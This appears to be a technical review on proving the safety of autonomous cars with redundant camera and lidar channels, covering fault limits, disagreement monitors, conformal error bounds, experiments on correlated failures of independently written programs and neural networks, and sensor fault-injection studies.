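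1. If every distance that reaches the controller is within ε of the truth, the car stays safe.
2. If the channels agree and at most f of them are faulty, the distance they give is within ε of the truth.
3. If the channels disagree, the car switches to a fallback that is safe from its state at that moment.

In every frame, meaning one round of readings, the channels either agree or disagree, so the three steps cover every case. Together they prove that

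if at most f channels are faulty in every frame, the car stays safe.

Agreement is no longer an assumption of the theorem, because the proof covers both possible results of the comparison. The fault limit is still an assumption, because step 2 uses it and no step establishes it. The monitor can't establish it either, because two channels that both read 5 m too long pass the comparison just as two accurate ones do.

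With the lidar and the monitor, designers no longer have to assume that the camera's error never exceeds 1 m. Instead, they have to assume that the camera and lidar are never both wrong by more than 0.5 m in the same frame. This may be easier to defend, since many things that cause camera errors don't affect a lidar. Without this assumption, the chance that the car becomes unsafe is at most the chance that, in some frame, the channels agree on a distance that is wrong by more than ε.

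A monitor's detection rate, the share of large errors that raise an alarm, can't replace step 2, which requires that every large error raise one. Suppose large errors occur in one frame in a thousand and the monitor detects 99% of them. One frame in 100,000 then contains an undetected large error, which at 10 frames a second is one every 2.8 hours.

The missed errors are also unlikely to be a random 1%. Suppose that of every 100 large errors, 99 affect one channel and one affects both channels in the same way. A comparison can catch all 99 but will miss the other, which is the case that the fault limit excludes. Testers who introduce faults into one channel at a time may measure a detection rate of 100%, but their tests don't cover shared errors.

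### Braking from 20 m/s

For step 1, suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². It gets a new reading every 0.1 s, so it may travel for another 0.1 s after passing the point where it should brake. It covers 20 × 0.1 = 2 m in that time and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, which makes 35.3 m. The reading may be 1 m too long, so the car has to brake when the measured distance falls to 36.3 m.

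For step 2, the designers assume f = 1 and use the midpoint of the two readings, which is then within 1 m of the truth whenever the channels agree.

Now suppose that both channels read 5 m too long. They agree perfectly. When the measured distance is 36.3 m, the obstacle is only 31.3 m away. The delay uses up 2 m, which leaves 29.3 m for braking, so the car reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 29.3) ≈ 7 m/s,

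or about 25 km/h. Even a shared error of 2 m, just 1 m more than the proof allows, results in a collision at 3.5 m/s. The arithmetic of the proof is right in both cases, but two channels are faulty and the designers assumed that at most one would be.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because the car has to choose a safe action just when it has lost its reliable distance measurement. It can use the last reading it accepted. If that reading was above 36.3 m, the obstacle was more than 35.3 m away, and one frame later it is more than 33.3 m away. The car needs 33.3 m to stop under full braking, so braking fully at once is safe.

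Gentler fallbacks may not stop the car in time. Braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 66.7 m, so a car that starts braking 40 m from the obstacle hits it at nearly 13 m/s. If the fallback is to hand control to a driver who needs two seconds to respond, the car covers 40 m before the driver brakes. Designers may also want to ignore brief disagreements to avoid nuisance alarms, but the car travels another 2 m before braking for each frame they ignore.

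Zheng and colleagues describe a common arrangement for this, the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler, verified one. The same restriction applies to the verified controller, which can guarantee safety only if the switch happens early enough for it to act.

Full braking at every disagreement would also be unpleasant, and dangerous for anyone following closely, a risk this proof leaves out. A milder fallback for a stationary obstacle ahead is to brake when the smaller reading falls to 35.8 m. If at most one channel is faulty, the obstacle can't be more than 0.5 m nearer than that reading, so the car is safe whether or not the channels agree. However, it brakes unnecessarily whenever a faulty channel reads too short. This rule still depends on the fault limit, so it doesn't help if both channels read 5 m too long. It also doesn't work for a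 quantity such as lane position, where an error in either direction is dangerous.

### Undetected errors over time

The theorem covers every frame of a drive, and there are many of them. Suppose the probability of an undetected large error is one in a billion per frame. An hour at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames, so the probability of at least one such error in an hour is at most

36,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.000036,

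or about one in 28,000. This is a *union bound*, which simply adds up the probabilities. It is valid however the errors in different frames are related.

The bound weights every bad frame equally, but a lasting error is much more dangerous than a brief one. Suppose a single frame reads 5 m too long and all the others are accurate. In most frames this has no effect on braking. At worst, it happens in the frame when the car should start braking, so the car starts 0.1 s late. It then travels an extra 2 m, which exceeds the 1 m margin, and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. A check on successive readings could probably prevent even this, because the measured distance would rise by 3 m when it should have fallen by 2 m.

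If the same error lasts for the whole approach, the measured distance still falls by the correct 2 m per frame, so a check on successive readings does not detect the error, and the car hits the obstacle at 7 m/s. If both channels fail to detect the obstacle, the car hits it at 20 m/s.

To miss the obstacle altogether, the channels have to be wrong for about 18 frames in a row, which is how long the car takes to cover the last 35.3 m. If errors in different frames were independent and each had a probability of one in a billion, this would never happen in practice. But if an error usually lasts as long as the obstacle is in view, 18 bad frames in a row are nearly as likely as a single bad frame. The union bound is 0.000036 per hour in both cases.

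For a given error rate per frame, errors that last longer begin less often. If each lasts 50 frames, about 0.0000007 begin per hour, a fiftieth of the union bound. So the bound overstates how often the channels go wrong, and it doesn't show when they go wrong or for how long. If only one frame in a thousand shows an obstacle near the braking point, and all the errors occur in those frames, the error rate in those frames is one in a million. For the braking proof, it would be more useful to know how often, per approach to an obstacle, a large error lasts long enough to delay braking dangerously.

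### Combining the confidence of several monitors

A car could keep estimating the probability that the assumptions of its safety proof hold, instead of assuming that a fault limit holds for the whole drive. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption a monitor that outputs a probability, then combines the outputs according to the logic of the proof. Each monitor has to be *calibrated*, which means that when it outputs 90%, the assumption holds about 90% of the time.

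If safety requires two assumptions to hold together, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them. Ruchkin and colleagues note that with redundant sensors, safety requires only that at least one of them works. For the two-channel car, this is the same as the fault limit f = 1. If the camera's monitor and the lidar's monitor both output 99%, the probability that at least one channel works is 99.99% if the channels fail independently, but only 99% if the same cause always makes both fail, as in the fog example.

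Ruchkin and colleagues' error bounds assume that, given the combined confidence, the assumptions hold or fail independently. They claim this is conservative but name violations with a shared cause as an exception, and shared causes are the main worry with redundant channels. Calibrating each monitor on its own data can't solve this problem, because solving it requires data on how the channels fail together. Two of the combination methods they tried do use such data, but they proved no error bounds for those methods.

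They tested the approach on two simulated systems, a small car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. On average, the product of the two monitors' outputs differed from the actual frequency of safe runs by 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. For the car, the individual monitors were off by 29 and 24 points. This accuracy can be good enough for deciding when to switch to a backup controller, but it is far too coarse to support a claim that something happens less than once in a million frames.

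### Estimation contracts

Carlone's estimation contracts come closer to a proof of step 2. They are conditions under which an algorithm is accurate despite *outliers* (measurements that can be wrong by any amount). They apply to many small measurements, such as points that a camera tracks, rather than to a few complete channels.

One of the algorithms looks for the answer that fits the largest number of measurements to within a known noise limit. Suppose there are n measurements, and d is the smallest number that can determine the answer. The contract requires at least (n + d)/2 good measurements, and any d of the good ones must be enough to determine the answer. The proof has three parts:

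1. The true answer fits all the good measurements, so the algorithm's answer must fit at least (n + d)/2 measurements too.
2. Two sets of that size, out of only n measurements, have at least d members in common. The algorithm's answer therefore fits at least d good measurements.
3. The true answer fits those same measurements, and they are enough to determine it, so the two answers can't be far apart.

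The maximum gap between them depends on the noise limit and on how precisely the shared measurements determine the answer. If each measurement is a complete estimate of the distance, then d = 1 and the contract requires more than half of the channels to be working, which is the familiar 2f + 1 requirement. The error is then at most 2η.

Estimating a single distance doesn't require a condition on which measurements are good, but fitting a plane does. In Carlone's example, an algorithm has to find a plane from 15 points, of which nine lie on the true plane and six are outliers. Three points determine a plane, so the contract requires (15 + 3)/2 = 9 good points, and the example meets that requirement. But four of the nine good points lie on a straight line, and the six outliers all lie on another plane through that line. That plane fits ten points, while the true plane fits only nine, so the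 algorithm picks the wrong plane even though most of the measurements are good.

So estimation contracts assume a limit on the number of outliers, which is a form of fault limit, and also make an assumption about geometry. Software can partly check the geometry by calculating the error bound from the measurements that the algorithm selected, but it can't count the outliers. The algorithm may also be unable to find the best-fitting answer in a reasonable time, since the problem is computationally hard in general. Carlone gives further contracts for faster, approximate methods.

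When outliers may be in the majority, Carlone turns to algorithms that return a short list of answers. With high probability, at least one answer is close to the truth, provided the good measurements meet certain conditions. The algorithms don't certify any single answer, but a controller could still use the list by choosing an action that is safe for every answer on it.

### Bounds calibrated on data

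Designers can avoid fault limits by measuring the error of the whole perception system on test runs where they know the true values. *Conformal prediction* turns such measurements into a guarantee. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use it for a vehicle that steers around obstacles with noisy position measurements. They simulated 500 five-second runs, sorted the largest estimation error from each run in increasing order, and used the 476th as the error bound.

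This works if a new run is *exchangeable* with the test runs, meaning that the probabilities would stay the same if the runs changed places. The new run's largest error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so it is within the bound with a probability of at least 476/501, or just over 95%. The argument holds for any error distribution and any dependence between errors at different moments of a run. Jahanshahi and Chen enlarge the obstacles by the error bound, with an allowance for growth between measurements, and prove that the vehicle avoids them for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%. The vehicle must start in a set of states that they certify in advance, because outside that set, as with the fallback in step 3, there may be no safe action left.

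Using the largest error in each run also solves the problem of persistent errors, because the method treats a whole run as a single sample. Separate bounds for each time step would not be enough, because, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out, prediction errors can be correlated across steps in any way. The paper notes that one remedy is to add up the failure probabilities of all the steps. Jahanshahi and Chen's runs have 250 steps, so a 95% guarantee for a whole run would allow each step a failure probability of only 0.02%. A bound at that level requires about 5,000 test runs, while the whole-run method can give the same 95% guarantee with as few as 19.

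For the two-channel car, designers could apply the method to the midpoint of the readings, using only runs in which the channels agreed throughout. The method would then count shared errors as often as they occur in the data, and designers would not need to assume a fault limit or independent failures. The resulting claim would also be much easier to test than a fault limit, because it concerns only how often errors occur.

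Exchangeability replaces the fault limit as the assumption, and it is easy to break. Runs in fog aren't exchangeable with runs in clear weather. Changing the controller can also break exchangeability, because the controller influences what the sensors record. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore ran their tests with the same controller and safety filter that the vehicle would use. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), on control from camera images, also assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and adds a check that the current input resembles the calibration data.

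Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over runs. If 5% of runs are in fog, a bound that always holds in clear weather and never in fog still meets a 95% guarantee. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) partly addresses this by calculating separate bounds for different regions of the state space, such as different positions of the vehicle, though it does so mainly for precision. In a test on the hill-climbing car, the separate bounds left much less uncertainty about where the car could end up than bounds that varied only with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an algorithm that searches for the best way to divide the states into regions. Dividing them by weather would require enough test runs in each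 kind of weather.

It also matters which moments a guarantee covers. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, estimate safety margins from images and distinguish a guarantee that covers every moment of an episode from one that covers a single moment chosen at random. Their monitors achieved the intended coverage on real driving data from Waymo. But a 95% guarantee for a random moment allows the bound to fail for one second in every 20-second episode, and that could be the second in which the car must start braking.

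A conformal bound that fails at most once in a million runs requires about a million test runs, all with known true distances. The method can therefore support a moderate claim about the car's ordinary driving much more easily than a claim about very rare shared errors.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, examine whether a bound still holds in a new environment. From training data, they calculate a range for the probability of each perception error, and they prove a limit on the risk that holds for every value in those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates fall within the ranges. This gives a guarantee with two probabilities, such as 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. Engineers must collect runs with known true states in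 the new environment before the car can rely on the guarantee there.

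## Experiments on whether separately built programs and neural networks fail together

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer for every test input, so they can count how often two programs or networks are wrong on the same input. They have done this with programs written by students and by AI agents, and with neural networks that classify images or detect objects. The programs and networks consistently failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but combining several versions still usually reduced errors.

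### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*N-version programming* means having N teams write the same program separately, running every version, and taking the majority output. Related designs were in service by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also wanted to test software with less effort by running two versions on many inputs and counting every matching output as correct. Two earlier experiments had used this method, so they could have missed any mistake that both versions shared.

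Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To decide, it checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false results.

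Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

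Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on only 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. By the same calculation, three or more programs should have failed together on less than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

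The shared mistakes involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from students at one university copying each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Mistakes like these fit Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are hard for everybody.

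### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. Almost five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entrance requirement, which came after the students' own testing. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by one of the critics, though they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually difficult. They also pointed out that nobody had data showing that a stricter process makes failures less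 correlated.

Avizienis and a colleague also ran their own experiment, in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. This count of mistakes in the program text doesn't show that the programs fail independently, because a vote fails when several programs are wrong on the same input. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause that too. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined how this happened among the 27 programs.

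Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted every case in which most of the programs failed, even though a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. They answered that a system that can't produce an output has also failed. The objection is stronger for a car that can brake when its channels disagree, because only matching errors then go undetected.

The evidence favors Knight and Leveson in the dispute about independence. Their reply cites a NASA experiment that used a development method close to the critics' own, with one of the critics on the team. Four universities produced 20 programs, and the team again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). A stricter development process might still reduce the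 number of joint failures, but neither side measured that. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence was false for the problem they tested, and said that N-version programming could still be useful.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, which together ran 23 language models, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 entrance tests like those of 1986. Ron and colleagues then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs.

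| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1 | 0.3 |

The bottom row and the 1986 voting figure follow from the published failure counts.

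Voting reduced average failures nearly twentyfold in the 1986 experiment and threefold in the 2026 experiment. But failures were not independent in either experiment, so assuming independence would greatly underestimate the failure rate. Voting left about 34 times as many failures as independence predicts in 1986, and more than 400 times as many in 2026.

The counts from 2026 also show where the improvement came from. They imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others shared the other ten of the 429 failures. About 31% of the possible groups of three include at least two of the 18 and therefore fail on all 419 inputs. Almost all the other groups never fail.

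The programs failed 387 times each on average, and about 157 of those failures came from this shared set. Nearly all the other 230 were failures of one program alone, and most of those came from a single bad program that failed 10,469 times. Voting removed almost all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. The average fell to a third even though voting barely affected the mistake that the programs shared, so a developer who saw that drop might wrongly conclude that voting protects against mistakes in general.

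That bad program also makes the excess of joint failures look smaller than it is. It fails so often that, if failures were independent, it would often fail together with another program by chance. Without it, the expected number of joint failures drops from 115 to about 31, while all 429 observed joint failures remain.

The most common mistake was again in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large when the points lie almost in a line. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a plain mistake, because whether three points fit inside a given circle has only one right answer.

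Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The choice of agent mattered more, since none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. But all 48 programs had passed their entrance tests, so no one could have used those tests to identify the Codex programs as more reliable.

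Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a modest benefit from voting on a wider range of tasks. They used 12 language models, mostly small or older ones, to write programs for 224 contest problems, and discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, a remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. That gain is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. The most reliable pair of models reached 97% voting together, but one of the two reached 98% alone.

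Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs failed for the same reason, even though the group showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. Similarly, two perception channels that fail on different test images may share a weakness that makes them fail together on some other image.

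### Image classifiers

A neural network learns from examples instead of following a specification, so its mistakes may have different causes from a programmer's. In an early measurement from 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to classify images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The two networks in each pair learned either from the same images or from separate halves of the collection. The table gives the correlation ρ between their errors and the joint error rates calculated from the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1 − p).

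| Training images | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST, separate | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR10, same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR10, separate | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% | 11% |

With two networks trained on the same EMNIST images, when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 74% of the time. Giving the two networks different architectures or initial weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation but not the joint error rate, because the individual networks became less accurate. The joint error rate stayed the same on EMNIST and rose on CIFAR10.

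The loss of accuracy is puzzling, since Gottschalk and colleagues say they gave every network the same amount of data to make the comparison fair. Some other difference between the two set-ups may have affected the results. The experiment still does not support the idea that separate data make networks fail independently.

They also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident group, it was 0.99 or 1.0, even with separate training data. That group presumably had few errors, and some of them may have come from mislabelled images. But for these networks, both being confident did not protect against a shared error.

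### Training networks to make different mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues next tried to remove the correlation during training. Whenever one network misclassified an image, they penalised the other for assigning probability to the same wrong answer. A weight λ set the strength of this penalty relative to the usual training objective, which rewards correct answers.

With a moderate penalty (λ = 7.5), the correlation between two EMNIST networks fell from about 0.7 to about 0.5. The networks were slightly less accurate individually, but adding their probabilities gave a combined accuracy nearly one percentage point above the 93.5% reached without the penalty. With λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, though statistical tests still rejected independence, and average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

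With five networks, the strongest penalty reduced the average correlation to 0.43 and the accuracy of the worst network to 39%. Without any special training, at least one of the five was right on 96% of images, so all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one image in 100,000. With the penalty, the share of images that at least one network got right was 97% at best, and it fell to 93% at the strongest setting. A network can make different mistakes from the others by making more mistakes, so lower correlation doesn't necessarily make a correct answer more likely.

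Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation much more. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks a flat picture of a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, as a simple substitute for different sensors. Without any penalty, the average correlation was about 0.25. The task was harder, with individual accuracies of 70% to 82%, but all five networks were wrong together on only about 3% of digits. That is still some 30 times as often as independence predicts. A strong penalty reduced the correlation further, to 0.15, but also cut three networks' accuracy to 25% or less.

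This supports using different sensors, but it doesn't show how strongly the errors of a camera and a lidar are correlated. The five views of a digit are all pictures of the same shape, while a lidar measures distance directly and has its own weaknesses. The networks in a car also do harder tasks and may start from the same pretrained model, which these experiments did not test. Shared training images raised the correlation more than anything else in the pairs experiment, so a shared pretrained model might also raise it.

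### Object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector in a car has to find every vehicle and pedestrian in view. It may find one and miss another, so counting whole images as right or wrong loses most of the information. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, define two measures that count objects instead:

- *Coverage* is the proportion of objects that at least one detector gets right.
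- *Certainty* is the proportion of objects that every detector gets right.

Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. In general, for an image x, let O(x) be the set of real objects together with any false detections, and Eᵢ(x) the set of those that detector i gets wrong. Then

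coverage = 1 − average of |E₁(x) ∩ E₂(x) ∩ …| / |O(x)|,

certainty = 1 − average of |E₁(x) ∪ E₂(x) ∪ …| / |O(x)|,

where the averages run over all the test images. An image with nothing in O(x) counts as having no errors. If only one detector reports an object that isn't there, the error counts as covered, because the others correctly reported nothing.

Nagao and Machida tested detectors on 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a simulated car. With one detector, coverage and certainty are necessarily equal, and here both were 80.6%. With five different detectors on the central camera, coverage rose to 95.6% and certainty fell to 62.8%. By definition, an extra detector can't lower coverage or raise certainty, so the sizes of these changes are more informative than their directions. For 4.4% of objects, all five detectors were wrong.

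Of all the pairs of detectors, FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, had the highest coverage. At least one of them was wrong on 32% of objects, and both were wrong on 7%. So in 78% of the cases with an error, only one was wrong, and comparing their outputs could have revealed the error. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family, at least one was wrong on 25% of objects, and both were wrong on 16%. Only one was wrong in just 38% of the cases with an error. Even FCOS and SSD didn't fail independently. Their average error rate was about 20%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 4% of objects instead of 7%.

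Nagao and Machida point out that high certainty can be a bad sign, because detectors that find the same objects also tend to miss the same ones. They advise adding a third detector that has low certainty with each of the first two. But a detector can also have low certainty because it is inaccurate. SSD, which belongs to the pair with the highest coverage, was the least accurate of the five detectors when tested alone.

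Nagao and Machida describe coverage as the best reliability that any voting rule could achieve, and certainty as the worst. Reaching that upper limit would require knowing which detector to believe about each object. Real voting rules did much worse. The best single detector scored 0.588 on mean average precision, a standard score that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The best combination scored 0.609, using four detectors and keeping any object that at least half of them reported.

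Adding cameras lowered the score from 0.522 with one camera to between 0.308 and 0.387 with five, depending on the voting rule. The cameras were up to 0.6 m to either side of the centre, and Nagao and Machida scored every camera's detections against the objects as seen from the central camera. Many of the errors may therefore come from the shift in viewpoint, which a real system would correct before comparing the cameras. So the five-camera results provide little evidence about whether different views produce independent failures.

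### Why these measures can't certify a frame

Both measures require *ground truth*, a record of what was really there. In the simulator, the software that places the cars and pedestrians supplies their positions. On the road, nobody can calculate either measure from the detectors' outputs alone.

When two detectors both report an empty road, coverage for that frame is 100% if the road is empty and zero if a pedestrian is standing there. We can't tell which from the detectors' outputs or from high average coverage on labelled images.

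Coverage can still help engineers choose detectors before a car is on the road. If two pairs of detectors are otherwise similar, the pair with fewer shared errors on realistic labelled images is the better choice. Engineers could also estimate how often errors will pass the comparison, if the images represent the roads where the car will drive.

### From a laboratory result to a deployed pair

One clear case of coinciding failures in a student exercise or a simulator is enough to prove that independence isn't automatic. Estimating the joint failure rate of a particular camera and lidar, however, requires data from those two channels on the roads where they will operate.

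Studies of real sensors don't necessarily measure joint failures either. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines disagreements between two detectors object by object and relates them to the objects' attributes. This can help explain when one channel misses an object that the other finds, but engineers have to separately count the objects that both miss. They can't assume that using different kinds of sensor makes such cases negligible, although *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that fusion software often assumes that different sensors degrade independently.

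Applying a correlation from one experiment to better channels is also risky. If two channels each failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures had a correlation of 0.25, they would fail together on about one input in 4,000. But Gottschalk and colleagues measured 0.25 on networks that were wrong about a quarter of the time, and the correlation might be quite different for channels that are wrong far less often.

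The evidence is mixed on whether failures become more or less correlated as reliability improves. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults in their programs involved two or more programs, and suggested that shared faults may be more likely to survive testing. If so, testing would make programs more reliable but leave their remaining failures more correlated. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger language models' failures were less correlated with other models' failures than weaker models' were.

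The failure rates that matter for safety are also much lower than these experiments can measure. In the 2026 experiment, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs had no failures in a million inputs. For a group chosen in advance, that result would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million unusual radar inputs correspond to about 20 years of service, but a car that takes 10 readings a second takes a million in about 28 hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

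## Sensor tests and accident reports in which one cause affected several channels

To defend a fault limit, engineers need to know which single events could make two channels faulty at once. They can find some by deliberately corrupting sensor data and watching what the car does, and others by reading accident reports. One documented case refutes a claim that two channels are never faulty together, but it provides very little evidence about how often that happens.

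### Corrupting the data on purpose

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes FADE, a program that adds sensor faults to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and looks for unsafe driving. The team modelled 16 camera faults, such as a cracked lens, and eight lidar faults, such as interference from another car's laser. They generated 100 simulated traffic scenarios for each fault and ran the whole experiment ten times.

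FADE runs every scenario with and without the fault, and counts a violation only if the fault-free run was safe. A search algorithm then adjusts the fault's settings to make the driving worse. A fault counts as dangerous in a scenario if more than five of the settings tried lead to a violation.

The table gives the average number of dangerous scenarios out of 100 for three causes that can affect either sensor.

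| Cause | Camera only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

These figures aren't failure rates, because the search looks for the worst settings. When Tian and colleagues chose settings at random, they found far fewer violations. They count collisions, running red lights and failing to reach the destination as violations, so a car that stopped safely because its sensors disagreed would also count.

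The two columns differ because Apollo gets its distances mainly from the lidar, so it can make up for a tilted camera but not for a tilted lidar. Having two sensors therefore didn't give Apollo a fault limit of one in any useful sense. It had no redundancy for the colour of traffic lights, since a lidar can't measure colour. When a camera fault tinted the image red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the junction.

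Tian and colleagues consider simultaneous faults in several sensors rare, so they usually injected one fault at a time, but they combined faults that share a cause, namely bumpy roads, sleet or strong light. Tilting and shifting both sensors made 95.9 scenarios dangerous, hardly more than tilting the lidar alone. They were more concerned about strong light, which overexposes the camera image and also reduces the lidar's range and the number of points it records, so neither sensor can compensate for the other. They report that this significantly increased the number of violations.

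Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real car, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users and a powerful torch as the light source. On average, 92% of the selected strong-light violations happened again, compared with about 60% of those involving a partly covered camera lens. The 92% is a good sign that the simulation was realistic, but it isn't the probability that strong light makes a car unsafe, because they selected only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation.

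They recorded how the car behaved, not whether the camera and lidar outputs matched, so it is unclear how many of these errors a comparison of the outputs would have caught. A comparison would miss a pedestrian whom glare hid from both sensors. If the lidar detected the pedestrian at close range, the channels would disagree, though perhaps too late for the car to brake.

### Causes that different sensors share

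Strong light affects the measurement itself, and it affects some sensors, such as radar, less than others. Other causes affect the mounting or the data after measurement, and using a different type of sensor protects much less against those.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The software category covers only the sensor's built-in programs, so it excludes errors a neural network makes in interpreting the scene. Several of the software faults apply to all three sensor types, including late or wrongly timed data, lost data and a crashed driver program.

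Late data can cause the same large error in both channels. Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and a fault in a shared computer delays both the camera and the lidar data by 0.4 seconds. The channels agree perfectly, but both overstate the distance to the obstacle by 8 m, because the car has travelled that far since the data were captured. In the braking example, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If only the camera data were late, the channels would differ by 8 m and immediately fail the comparison. A 0.4-second delay is half the maximum of 0.8 seconds that the fault-injection software released with the taxonomy can apply to camera and lidar data.

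In the same software, a camera whose driver program has crashed keeps supplying its last good image, while a lidar whose driver has crashed supplies no points. If one crash affected both sensors just after the camera had recorded a clear road, a program that didn't check for these failures might treat both outputs as evidence that nothing was ahead. Designers can guard against this by having the software raise an alarm whenever an image repeats exactly or a lidar records nothing, not even the ground.

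Calibration faults arise when a sensor no longer points where the software assumes, or when heat changes its measurements. If the lidar alone turns by one degree, an object 30 m ahead appears about half a metre to one side, and a comparison with the camera may reveal the shift. If a bump turns a roof rack that holds both sensors, they place the object in the same wrong position. A hot day could change the calibration of both a lidar and a radar, but there is no reason to expect their errors to match.

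The last category includes weather combined with wear. A small crack in a camera lens may do little harm until moisture gets in. A lidar with a worn scanning mechanism may work well enough in clear air but develop shifting blind spots in fog. In the taxonomy, these combinations are inferred from the individual faults rather than observed on the road, so they are hypotheses to test. They are plausible because wear can build up unnoticed in several sensors over months, and fog can then expose it in all of them at once.

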